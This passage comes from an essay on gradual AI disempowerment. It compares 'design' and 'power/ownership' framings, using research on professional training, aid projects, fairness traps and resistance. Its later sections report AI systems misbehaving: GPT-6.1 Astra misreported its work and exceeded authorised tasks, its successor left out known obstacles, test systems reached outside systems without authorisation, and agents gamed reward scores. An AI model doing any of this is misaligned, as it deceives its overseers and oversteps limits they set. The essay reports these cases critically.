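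Some of the later study's other questions come closer to problem framing. By their final year, more students rejected the claim that an engineer's first duty is to the employer, and more rejected the claim that users are wholly responsible for risky uses of a new technology. But when students ranked seven considerations in engineering work, health and safety came first every time and social considerations came last, perhaps because the item was vague. Even a steady or rising concern for public welfare wouldn't show that students were moving towards the power framing. An engineer could care a great deal about the public, accept responsibility for what she builds, and conclude that she should build it better, which is the design framing.

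Neither study included students from other fields, so they measure only the change among engineers in the equation above. If history students also become less idealistic by the time they graduate, we can learn little about engineering from Cech's result. Howland and colleagues cite work by Canney and Bielefeldt that compares fields within engineering. At five US universities, environmental engineering students felt more social responsibility than civil engineering students, who felt more than mechanical engineering students. The differences were largest among first-years. If training had caused them, they should have been larger among students near the end of their degrees, so this looks more like people choosing fields that suit them.

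### What graduate school teaches people to notice

In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) compared students across fields, which the two engineering surveys did not do. They tested graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan at the start of their first year, then retested many of them two years later.

Many of the questions concerned everyday life. In one, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by saying that crime has fallen by 12% since the chief took office, and students had to choose the fact that would most weaken this defence. The correct answer was that crime had fallen by 18% in the two nearest cities of similar size. In another, students had to decide which health forms an airport official must turn over to check that everyone entering the country has had a cholera inoculation. This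 question tested reasoning about rules of the form "if this, then that".

Psychology students improved dramatically on questions about statistics and research methods, and medical students improved substantially. Law and chemistry students showed no reliable improvement. On the "if–then" questions, law, medical and psychology students improved over the two years, but chemistry students didn't. All four groups improved slightly, and by similar amounts, on a verbal reasoning test that served as a control.

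These results match what the fields teach. Psychologists and doctors work with uncertain data and complicated causes, while lawyers get a lot of practice with permissions and obligations. The first two years of chemistry involved little of either. Students who took both tests started with similar scores on the two kinds of reasoning that later diverged. Separately, 129 medical students took the test twice about six weeks apart and did no better the second time, so practice with the test can't explain the gains.

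A smaller comparison of first- and third-year psychology doctoral students at the University of California, Los Angeles, suggests that the name of the degree matters less than the work students do for it. In the social branches, such as clinical and developmental psychology, first-years answered 40.5% of the statistics and methods questions correctly and third-years answered 64.2%. In the branches closer to natural science, third-years did slightly worse than first-years, but there were only 17 of these students across both years and the difference could easily be chance.

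Selection could still explain part of the difference. People who enjoy messy questions about human behaviour may choose psychology and then learn its methods more readily than a chemist would. Still, this is good evidence that studying a field can change how students reason about matters outside it. The claim about AI depends on that effect, because few computer scientists take courses on why governments listen to taxpayers.

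But it gives little support to the idea of trained incapacity. Students gained skills that their fields used, and no group reliably lost any. Chemists are also a poor stand-in for engineers who work on AI, since machine learning uses a lot of statistics.

The test also scored answers as right or wrong. In the police question, one of the answers Lehman and colleagues marked wrong was that crime depends mostly on social and economic conditions beyond officials' control. A political economist might consider that the most important fact about the town. The students learned to judge whether a police chief had reduced crime, and the question was written on the premise that this was what mattered.

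### Two weeks of economics for judges

A course for American judges provides a stronger test. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) studies the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, founded in 1976 by Henry Manne, a leader of the law-and-economics movement. The movement applies economic reasoning to legal questions. For two weeks, economists such as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson lectured judges on supply and demand, property rights, regulation and basic statistics. Almost half of all federal judges eventually attended.

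Comparing those judges with judges who never attended would repeat the mistake of comparing engineers with social scientists after graduation. Attenders already differed from other judges before the course, and Republican appointees were a little more likely to attend. Ash and colleagues therefore limited their main analysis to attenders and compared those who went in different years. For about a decade the course had more applicants than places and accepted judges in the order they applied. The exact year a judge attended was therefore partly a matter of luck, and the judge's party did not reliably predict it.

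Leaving out some extra controls, their model is:

$$Y_{ijct} = \alpha_j + \alpha_{ct} + \gamma\,\text{After}_{jt} + \varepsilon_{ijct}$$

*Y* is the outcome of case *i*, for example whether judge *j* votes against a government agency. *α<sub>j</sub>* covers everything permanent about the judge, including the party of the president who appointed her, and *α<sub>ct</sub>* covers whatever affected everyone on court *c* in year *t*, such as a new statute. *After* is 1 once the judge has taken the course and 0 before, *γ* is the effect of attending, and *ε* is the unexplained variation. Courts assign most cases to judges at random, so colleagues on the same court in the same year face similar cases. The main assumption is that judges who attended in different years would have changed in the same way without the course.

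Judges who had attended the course used more economic language in their opinions. Few opinions contain terms like "externality" or "transaction costs", so a simple count would have missed most of the change. Ash and colleagues instead used an algorithm that places words close together when they occur in similar contexts, and measured how close each opinion was to a list of such terms. The judges also ruled against regulatory agencies more often, particularly in labour and environmental cases, and imposed harsher criminal sentences. The course barely covered criminal law, so its influence seems to have extended beyond what it taught directly.

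The result for language is the least secure, because it is no longer statistically significant when non-attenders are included. Ash and colleagues think those judges were picking up economic ideas elsewhere. The results for labour and environmental cases and for sentencing still hold when non-attenders are included. In an earlier version, Ash and colleagues made broader claims than in the published abstract, also reporting laxer antitrust enforcement and more conservative rulings in economic cases. The design can detect only short-run effects, since everyone in the main sample eventually attends. It also can't show how judges who never wanted to attend would have responded.

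Even so, this is the best evidence that training can change how professionals judge a problem. The judges were experienced and had chosen their profession long before. They had jobs for life, so they had less reason than most to please an employer, though some may have hoped for promotion to a higher court. Their party background stayed the same, but they had now spent two weeks learning economics.

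But they had learned a particular selection of economics. George Priest, who often taught on the course, recalled that Manne gave liberal economists topics far from their own work. Most of the money came from companies and foundations that favoured business. Manne once wrote to eleven large corporations, emphasising antitrust, and within weeks each had sent him $10,000. Training and funding are hard to separate as explanations in this case, because the funders paid for the training. An AI company or a charity could likewise influence how people frame disempowerment by funding their training, without telling any researcher what to conclude.

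The judges also make it harder to speak of a single social scientist's framing. Training in economics made them more sceptical of regulators, whereas the economist Kasy wants the public to have more control over AI. If training produced both views, the kind of economics they learned must matter a great deal.

### Does economics make people selfish?

Researchers have long argued over whether economics teaches self-interest or attracts people who are already self-interested. Ash and colleagues list several studies in which economics students differ from other students. Economics students would share less of a possible lottery win (Selten and Ockenfels, 1998), thought it fairer to raise prices when demand surges (Frey and Meier, 2005), and were keener to maximise profit in hypothetical business decisions (Rubinstein, 2006). Using Chilean data, Paredes, Paserman and Pino (2020) found that students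 majoring in economics gave more sexist answers in surveys. We can't tell from these differences alone whether studying economics caused them.

Experiments can answer part of this question because the researcher decides who gets the training. Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018) found that a brief economics lesson significantly changed how people behaved towards one another, including how much they contributed to a common good. Stantcheva (2021) showed people a short video about the trade-off between redistribution and economic efficiency, and their support for progressive taxes rose, which is not what we would expect if economics made everyone more selfish. But a lesson or video is much shorter than a degree, and its effects may fade.

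Cantoni and colleagues (2017) studied a longer intervention, a new school curriculum in China that reached different students at different times. It made students more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. This matters for the fourth explanation in the table. If courses can change people's politics, and politics affects how they frame disempowerment, then comparing engineers and social scientists who hold the same politics today would miss part of the effect of their training. Researchers would need to know what they believed before they enrolled.

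### Engineers who ask for political remedies

None of these studies included questions about AI. They make it plausible that training contributes to the two framings, but they don't isolate its effect on how people frame disempowerment, and the other explanations could still account for much of the difference.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked for government action in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter is hard to reconcile with the idea that a technical education prevents people from seeing political remedies. It also counts against the view that employees simply adopt whichever framing suits their employer, though a company may welcome rules that bind its competitors too.

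The letter is much weaker evidence against a tendency. People choose whether to sign, so we can't infer from the signatures how common a view is among technical staff, or how it compares with the views of economists or lawyers. People can also want the government to act without holding the power framing. A government can tell companies how to build and test their systems without changing ownership, and someone who asks for that may still think the fault lies in the design.

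Earlier evidence suggests that people's degrees do not explain the whole difference. Computer scientists are divided over AI safety and AI ethics, and in the experiment with executives, the accountants' answers reflected their current work.

Researchers could isolate the effect of training by assigning people to courses at random, much as chance decided when judges attended theirs. Suppose an AI safety training programme has many more qualified applicants than places. The organisers could draw lots to send some applicants on a technical alignment course, some on a course in political economy, and the rest to a waiting list. Before the courses and a year afterwards, everyone would read the same account of a ministry that automates its benefits offices and explain what they think the problem is. Researchers who didn't know which group each person was in would then classify the answers by framing.

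The groups would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, a study needs about this many people in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here *p<sub>1</sub>* and *p<sub>2</sub>* are the shares of each group that blame ownership. If the political economy course raised the share from 50% to 60%, the study would need about 385 people per group to detect the effect. If it raised the share to 70%, about 90 per group would be enough. A study of one small fellowship could detect only a very large effect, so several programmes would have to pool their applicants.

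People who apply for a course in AI safety have already chosen a direction, so a second study should start earlier. Where a university admits students to computer science by exam score, applicants who just reach the cut-off are much like those who just miss it, and many who miss it will study something else. Researchers could ask both groups about disempowerment before they enrol, when they graduate and after each change of job. The answers before enrolment would reveal any selection, and the later ones would show whether people change their minds at university or when they start a paid job. Collecting some answers under people's names and others anonymously would help separate what they believe from what they think their employer wants to hear.

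## What does the design framing miss?

The design framing directs attention to mechanisms. Critics say it leaves out conflicts between people, the chance that people will fight back, and who has the right to decide. Anthropologists made similar complaints about foreign aid long before researchers worried about AI.

### How Lesotho became a country of farmers

In the mid-1970s the World Bank, Canada's aid agency and the government of Lesotho began a project to develop farming in the high mountains around Thaba-Tseka. Little of the land could support crops, so the planners concentrated on livestock and grazing. The anthropologist James Ferguson argued in *The anti-politics machine* (1990) that the planners had badly misread the country.

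The planners knew that farms in Lesotho earned little. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a summary of Ferguson's argument, they assumed that a less developed country must live mainly from farming. They therefore took low crop income to mean that people were subsistence farmers who needed better tools. They also thought failing farms explained why young men had gone to work in South Africa, which surrounds Lesotho.

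Another anthropologist, Colin Murray, reported in 1980 that migrants' earnings supplied about 70% of the average rural household's income, and crops only about 6%. In 1977 nearly 130,000 men from Lesotho worked in South Africa's mines, out of a population of about 1.25 million. In 1863 a writer described Lesotho as the granary of its neighbours, but soon afterwards it lost much of its best farmland to white settlers.

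Ferguson asked what such projects do, rather than why they fail. In *Humanity interview with James Ferguson, pt. 1* (Gilman and Ticktin, 2013), he said it was a mistake to dismiss the planners as bad anthropologists, because they weren't trying to do anthropology. They were producing "usable objects", descriptions of the country that an agency could attach a programme to. An aid agency could use a description of the country as a nation of peasants who lack roads and good cattle, but not as a nation of miners whose wages depend on apartheid, because it couldn't abolish apartheid.

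The project did little for farming. When it fenced off pasture for a grazing association, people cut the fence and burned down the manager's office. It did give the government more offices, staff and procedures in the district, but not much more control. Ferguson called this an "anti-politics machine" because it extended the state's power while officials discussed the project in terms of livestock. His evidence comes mainly from one project in an unusually dependent country, so it can't show how often aid works this way.

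Tania Murray Li's *The Will to Improve* (2007) describes similar programmes in Indonesia and calls the process "rendering technical". In a passage quoted in the reading guide *Thought Provokers*, she separates two steps. Experts first identify deficiencies that need correcting, then describe them as a bounded set of things they know how to measure and adjust. Questions about who owns the land and who works for whom tend to drop out at the second step. They can return, as they did when landless farmers in the highlands of Sulawesi occupied part of a national park that planners had hoped to protect by helping its neighbours earn a living elsewhere.

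Both steps appear in research on disempowerment. Researchers describe people's loss of influence as weak feedback or a poor training signal, which they know how to study. That description leaves out who profits from the loss. Adding a political scientist to the team may not be enough to correct this. Venugopal (2022) argues in *Rendering Politics Legible in Development* that aid planners see politics as a source of uncertainty that could disrupt their projects, and study it to bring it under control. An alignment researcher who asks only how public opposition might upset a safety plan treats politics the same way.

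### Five traps in fairness research

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) made a related criticism of their own field, in which researchers tried to build machine learning algorithms that treat people fairly. They drew on Agre and Forsythe, earlier critics of the AI field's habits, and on other research into how technology and society shape each other.

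Computer scientists learn early to treat a system as a black box, defined by its inputs and outputs. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of a whole court or workplace, not of the software that is one part of it. They describe five mistakes, which they call traps, and illustrate them mostly with software that scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The last column of the table extends the traps to disempowerment.

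| Trap | The mistake | In the courts | In disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Modelling only part of the system that has to be fair | A tool promises equal treatment, but judges follow only some of its scores | Researchers improve a chatbot and ignore the employer who is replacing its users |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a place where social conditions differ | A tool that suits one court's concerns goes to another court | Regulators use the same oversight rule for a hospital and a newspaper |
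| Formalism | Replacing a contested idea with a formula | Designers treat fairness as one equation | Human influence becomes the share of decisions that people sign |
| Ripple effect | Ignoring how a tool changes the people around it | Judges come to care most about dangerousness, because the tool measures it | Officials forget how to decide cases without software |
| Solutionism | Never asking whether to build the tool | Designers keep improving the score | Engineers perfect a ministry's AI without asking whether it needs one |

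The traps also occur outside computing. French engineers designed generators and light bulbs for West Africa without considering how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity, and the equipment failed there. In another case, two similar hospitals bought the same model of CT scanner, and radiologists and technicians used it in an existing struggle over who would run the machine and interpret its results.

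Selbst and colleagues want researchers to keep using mathematics but advise them to include at least one social element, such as a judge or a regulator, in any system they model. They also warn against redefining a problem to fit an existing solution, a point close to Kaplan's law of the instrument.

Computing teachers have since added the traps to their courses. *Science and Technology Studies*, part of an online course on responsible machine learning, explains them to students, and slides with the original paper's title introduced them in the first week of a computer science course at George Mason University in 2023. We don't know whether those students design anything differently as a result.

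In 2019 researchers mostly worried that a tool built for one task would be used in another setting. Companies now sell a single language model for almost every setting, so they can't adapt it to all of them in advance. Kulveit and colleagues avoid the framing trap better than most fairness researchers did, since they model whole economies and states. They are more exposed to the formalism trap, because they describe what people want as something an economy can be more or less aligned with.

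### When people want different things

The risk scores also show how a single target can hide a conflict. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a widely used scoring tool, made different kinds of errors for black and white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true, as an invented example shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
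|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and would reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged but would not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Share of those who would not reoffend whom the tool flags | 40% | 10% |

In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags would reoffend, and it flags 60% of those who would. But people in group A who would not reoffend are four times as likely as their counterparts in the other group to spend the months before trial in jail because of a mistake. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, no tool can equalise all three of these rates. An official who wants reliable flags and a defendant who fears a false one therefore want different things from a "fair" tool, and Selbst and colleagues point out that this conflict can't be resolved mathematically.

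Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, applies this kind of criticism to alignment in general. He works at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, so the objection doesn't come only from social scientists. He argues that combining people's preferences doesn't remove their disagreements about values, and that whoever designs the method for combining them settles those disagreements, perhaps without noticing. For example, researchers who wanted to remove gender bias from software that represents words as numbers deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to decide which association was a harmful stereotype and which was part of a word's meaning.

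*Contesting AI Safety*, the Tech Policy Press article, asks "safety for whom?" It cites Kamala Harris, then US vice president, who told a 2023 AI safety summit that when an abusive partner threatens a woman with deepfake photographs, the threat could be existential for her. One could similarly ask whose influence AI would reduce.

Lesotho's miners complicate the claim that institutions respond to people they need. In 1977 they made up a quarter of the South African mining industry's black workforce, and the industry could hardly have done without them. Yet they had no vote in South Africa and little say over their pay. Black workers' unions later helped to end apartheid, so employers' dependence on black workers gave those workers some power once they could organise. Kulveit and colleagues are probably right that such dependence matters. But averaging "human influence" over everybody would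 hide how little the miners had and who benefited from that.

Großmann discusses a reply by Gabriel and Keeling, who accept that values differ and propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process. He finds this more plausible than searching for one correct set of values, but says it only moves the problem to choosing the process. That may still be progress, because people who disagree about an outcome can sometimes agree on how to decide it. Kulveit and colleagues can set such conflicts aside for absolute disempowerment, because it threatens nearly everyone. The conflicts are harder to set aside for the years before it, when some people are losing their jobs and others are getting rich.

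### Jedlička's missing resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out organised opposition. He examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He writes that both papers include only positive feedback, where each change encourages more of the same, and omit negative feedback, which counteracts change as a thermostat does. He traces this omission to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt.

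He adds several social mechanisms, beginning with interpretation. People act on what they believe, whether or not it is true, so workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause. Acting on a belief can also make it come true, as when customers who wrongly expect their bank to fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money.

Beliefs can lead people to mobilise when they share goals and have the resources and political opportunity to act together. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly over AI. Jedlička thinks the workers AI displaces may organise better than earlier ones did, because many are highly skilled. He also expects countermobilisation. People whose livelihoods depend on AI companies could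 form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to oppose "anti-AI radicals".

Early decisions can also be hard to undo. In 1846, Britain passed a law to settle a dispute between railway companies over track width, and the choice constrained railways afterwards. Jedlička expects early rules and technical choices about AI to have similar effects. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds and in different ways in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world.

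His last mechanisms are psychological. People may become attached to AI systems and defend them. In one study he cites, young children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for security when their mothers were away. Other people may feel that AI restricts their freedom and try to win it back, a response psychologists call reactance.

Jedlička argues that if these mechanisms are strong enough, the expectation of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity", the point at which people's responses become powerful enough to redirect AI's development. A prediction of disempowerment could then lead people to prevent it.

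AI-loyalists and children who love their robots would speed disempowerment up rather than act as negative feedback, and early decisions could entrench either side. Jedlička therefore makes a stronger case that the future is unpredictable than that resistance would succeed. He acknowledges this, describing his historical examples as aids to thought and saying that his framework is not a predictive model. He also admits that a revolt could fail and strengthen the people it was aimed at.

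Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, including strikes, boycotts and revolution, and they describe how societies slowly develop "antibodies" to new dangers such as spam and online radicalisation. But they expect these defences to weaken, because unions would lose their bargaining power and a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early. The disagreement is therefore about how strong resistance will be and how long it will last.

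A small model makes this clearer. Let *x* be the share of important decisions that AI makes, and let *Δx* be the change in one year:

$$\Delta x = (1-x)(a - bx)$$

If nobody objected, institutions would hand over to AI a fraction *a* of the decisions people still make each year. Resistance reduces that fraction by *bx*, where *x* is the share of decisions already handed over, because people push back harder as they lose more. If *b* is larger than *a*, the handover stops when *x* reaches *a/b*. With *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.25, for example, it stops at 40%. If competition doubles *a*, it stops at 80%. If surveillance instead cuts *b* to 0.10, the handover continues toward 100%. Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues leave out *b*. They could answer that AI will raise *a* and lower *b*.

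### Texas, California and the reply from competition

Two American states showed resistance in 2026. Texas paused approvals for data centres, and California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone.

A pause on new data centres could slow disempowerment by making computing scarcer, which would make it more expensive to replace people. One state acting alone could have only a small effect, because developers can build elsewhere and a firm in Texas can rent computing power from another state. People may also oppose a data centre because of its noise or its demand for water and electricity, without objecting to what the computers do. Stopping it wouldn't necessarily give anyone more influence over an employer or a government.

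California's ban deals with influence more directly because it requires a person to take part in the decision, but its value depends on how that person behaves. Selbst and colleagues note that some judges defer to risk scores, some ignore them, and others depart from them in biased ways. A manager who approves 199 of a program's 200 recommendations has hardly made the decisions herself, though a dismissed worker at least has somebody to question. A rule about how employers fire people also doesn't stop them from replacing a whole department with software, as long as a person decides to do it.

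Both measures show that people can still get governments to act against the wishes of AI companies or employers. That contradicts any scenario in which the public is passive. But it is also consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since state governments still need voters, workers and taxpayers. A better test would be whether such rules survive once firms start moving to states without them.

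Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat many such rules. They quote MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that under competition between states, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". They also cite a 2015 article by Allan Dafoe, which they read as saying that individuals may be free to resist for a while, but economic and military rivalry limits the eventual outcome. Jedlička cites the same article when he defines technological determinism. If Kulveit and colleagues read Dafoe correctly, the Luddites are a poor precedent for Jedlička, because they resisted and the machines still spread.

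The writers' strike had a better result. The studios agreed not to credit AI as a writer or require writers to use it. But the studios needed scripts, and the writers could refuse to supply them. A strike by people whom AI has already replaced would cost their former employer nothing. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the future, people should secure rules while employers and governments still need them, and hope that those rules become hard to change.

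People who resist also need information that engineers can help provide. The Luddites could see the machine that threatened them, but when a program rejects a woman's claim for benefits, she may think an official read it. If the office had to publish how often its staff overrule the program, she and others would know whether to complain about the staff, the software or the minister who bought it. Some of the measurements Kulveit and colleagues propose could help campaigners in this way.

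Kulveit and colleagues also recognise that some people gain from the process. They write that AI companies oppose certain regulations to protect their profits, and that some people in romantic relationships with AI try to reduce the stigma for their own benefit. But they present these mainly as incentives that push towards disempowerment, and say little about who would organise against it, with what allies, or what those people would need to win.

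### Working well without the right to decide

An arrangement is legitimate when the people it governs accept that those in charge have the right to decide, even if they dislike a particular decision. Philosophers add that this acceptance should be deserved. Good results can help make an arrangement legitimate, but they may not be enough.

In 2020 the pandemic forced schools in England to cancel their exams. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers what grade each student would probably have got in the A-levels that decide university places. It then used an algorithm to adjust the grades, based largely on each school's past results, and lowered nearly 40% of them. This kept national results fairly close to those of earlier years, as Ofqual had intended. Students protested, and within days the government dropped the algorithm and used the teachers' grades.

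Part of the objection was technical. Small classes, which were more common at private schools, escaped much of the adjustment, and a better algorithm could have corrected that. But a strong student at a weak school could also complain that her grade depended on the results of students who had sat the exam before her. Better predictions would not have resolved that complaint, because she wanted examiners to judge her own work.

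The law often makes the same distinction between a result and how someone reached it. Selbst and colleagues point out that an employer who fires a woman because of her race has broken the law, while one who fires her for another reason may not have, although she loses her job either way. A system that judges only outcomes would treat the two cases alike.

A designer can reply that legitimacy is one more design requirement. Ofqual could have consulted students earlier, explained its method and offered a proper appeal, and engineers can build explanations and appeals into software. These steps would remove many grievances, but somebody must still decide who hears the appeals and whether those people may abolish the system or only correct its errors. If Ofqual had made these choices alone, students could reasonably have asked who gave it the authority.

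An AI system can also change what people find acceptable. Großmann warns that AI may alter the values by which people later judge it, for instance by making them more comfortable with machines that act on their own. A government could then automate its offices and see satisfaction rise each year while citizens lost the ability to change how those offices worked. A satisfaction survey would not measure that loss. It would be more useful to know whether people who changed their minds could still get rid of the system, as England's students did in less than a week.

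## What does the power and ownership framing miss?

Kasy argues that whoever controls the means of prediction chooses what AI systems pursue, so redistributing that control would change what the systems pursue. He makes three assumptions that could each be wrong: that the systems do roughly what their owners choose, that owners are fairly free to choose, and that people would regain influence if they took the owners' place.

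### When a system pursues something else

Kasy recognizes that a system can pursue a different objective from the one its owner chose. His brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity gives the example of feeds that use click-bait to win quick clicks when the aim was to hold users' interest for longer. But he thinks people typically object to AI because of the objective itself, and rarely because a system failed to achieve it.

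Alignment researchers describe two main ways the gap arises. In reward misspecification, developers train a system on a score that doesn't capture what they want. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and keep hitting the same targets. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

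The same could happen in a benefits office. Suppose developers train an AI agent to handle complaints and count every closed complaint as a success. The agent can properly resolve 10 complaints an hour or close 60 with a form letter, so training will favour the form letter. This could happen even if the minister, the software company and the claimants all wanted the complaints resolved.

In goal misgeneralisation, the score is correct, but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same score in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a video game in which they had to reach a coin, always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. They still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but they had learned to go right. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much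 rarer. But to use that remedy, developers have to guess which other goals earn the same score in training.

New owners would still face both problems. If a citizens' assembly took over the benefits office and voted for complaints to be resolved, someone would still have to turn that decision into a score and check what the agent had learned.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. It had designed the model to do more complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't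 quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work.

A conflict of interest doesn't easily explain this, because OpenAI wanted to sell a model that followed instructions and its customers presumably wanted to buy one. The company controlled the data, computing power and expertise, but still couldn't get the behaviour it wanted in time for the launch. This wasn't an isolated difficulty, since OpenAI and Anthropic both reported incidents in 2026 in which AI systems under test accessed outside systems without authorisation.

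OpenAI improved on the shelved model enough to sell a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November. By then, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had resumed training its most capable systems after a brief pause and had cut off their internet access. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

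The difficulty may grow with the models' abilities. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report, relays Axios interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said that some unreleased models were more capable than any on sale but harder to control in internal tests, and that some might never be released to the public. Neither company had announced a general halt. These accounts come mostly from the companies and their staff, who have reasons to describe their models as powerful. Outsiders can't check how often GPT-6.1 Astra strayed.

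Kasy could reply that commercial pressure helps create the gap. Customers pay for finished tasks, so a company has reason to reward a model for finishing them, and a model trained that way may learn to work around the need for permission. That is plausible, but it would explain only why the company chose a poor score, and an owner with no interest in profit could still choose one by mistake.

### Chatbots, agents and public debate

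Kasy says that citizens can decide what an AI system should maximise without understanding how it works. *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk* (Tao, 2026), a review of Kasy's book, replies that knowing the objective may not be enough to know what the system does. A program that predicts exam results may rely on hidden proxies or accidental patterns in its data. Its owner could publish the objective, data, code and all the program's internal numbers, and people might still not understand why it made a particular decision. An assembly would therefore need technical tests to check whether a system was following its instructions.

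Tao also thinks Kasy's argument fits predictive AI better than generative or agentic AI. A predictive system answers a question somebody has already defined, such as which applicants an employer should interview. A generative system produces text or images, and an agentic one takes many steps on its own. An agent organising an office move, for example, decides whom to contact and what to buy. The employer chose the final objective, but nobody settled those smaller questions in advance.

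Generative systems could also influence citizens before they exercise democratic control over AI. Tao points to persuasive text, fake images and artificial companions, which may change what citizens believe and whom they trust. Those citizens would sit in the assemblies that Kasy wants to put in charge. Tao concludes that societies must protect the conditions for democracy as well as extend democratic control to AI.

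Kasy's brief partly answers this objection. It treats a language model as a system that maximises a weighted combination of how well it predicts the next word and how good its ratings are. Owners can express their values through the ratings. Kasy cites as an example Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which regularly produced far-right and antisemitic posts in the summer of 2025.

Grok's posts praising Hitler are a less clear case than Kasy suggests. Musk blamed them on the chatbot being too compliant with its users, which is an engineer's explanation. But his company had recently instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The owner chose a direction, and the chatbot probably went further than he wanted. A critic who looked only at the owner's choice, or an engineer who fixed only the compliance, would miss part of the problem.

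### Owners who can't afford to stop

Even if a company's AI did exactly what it was asked, the managers might feel forced to hand over decisions they would rather keep. Suppose two companies face the same choice between keeping people in charge and fully automating their decisions. The table uses invented figures to show one company's yearly profit, in millions.

| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival automates |
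|---|---|---|
| Company keeps people in charge | 8 | 3 |
| Company automates | 10 | 5 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns 2 more by automating. So both automate and earn 5 each, when they would have earned 8 each by keeping people in charge. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Customers may gain through lower prices, so the lost profit isn't necessarily a loss to society. But the managers at both companies no longer make the decisions, and no other group of people has taken over.

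Kulveit and colleagues think influence could pass to AI systems in this way, and that some systems might even effectively own themselves. The power framing focuses on who profits, and shareholders would still profit here. But they may be unable to tell whether the company's decisions are good, or to bring back human managers without losing money.

Anthropic has faced the choice in the table, by its own account. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, citing what would happen if one developer paused for safety while others carried on.

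OpenAI's behaviour in the same year is evidence on the other side. In August it slowed work on an earlier Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities, which Axios thought might be a first for a leading AI company. Then it held back GPT-6.1 Astra at some commercial cost. So competition leaves companies some room to choose, at least when they are near the front, though it may not leave them much time. OpenAI was selling a replacement within two months, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, and advertised it as better than Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work. We can't tell whether OpenAI would have waited longer without a rival.

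Kasy is suspicious of such arguments. According to Tao, he regards the appeal to rivalry between countries as a myth that people use to justify rapid and largely unchecked AI development. He has a point, because a company that prefers profit can always claim that competition gave it no choice. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called for a slower pace in September, which they might do either because competition keeps them from slowing down alone or because they want credit for caution. A better test is whether they accept a binding limit that also applies to their rivals.

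### Making owners pay

The power side's best reply to both objections is that a company that can't control a system can usually still decide not to use it. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra supports this reply, because OpenAI could keep the model off the market even though it couldn't make it stay within its instructions. Jain described the decision as involving a trade-off. Engineers can measure how often a model exceeds its instructions, but somebody has to decide how often is too often and whose losses count.

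Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its caution but objects that a private company made the decision. OpenAI's customers and other people whose systems the model might have reached apparently had no formal say. On this view, the gap between the objectives an owner chooses and those a model pursues is a reason to bring in the power framing, because the public bears some of the risk that the owner accepts.

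Liability law can change the owner's choice. Let *p* be the yearly chance that a fully automated company causes serious harm, and *D* the damages it would have to pay. Automating then costs the company an expected amount

$$L = p \times D$$

In the table, automation brings in 2 more than keeping people in charge, so the company does better by keeping people in charge once *L* exceeds 2. If *p* is 1% a year, damages must exceed 200 million for *L* to pass that threshold. The rival faces the same law, so neither company has to fear that the other will gain by automating.

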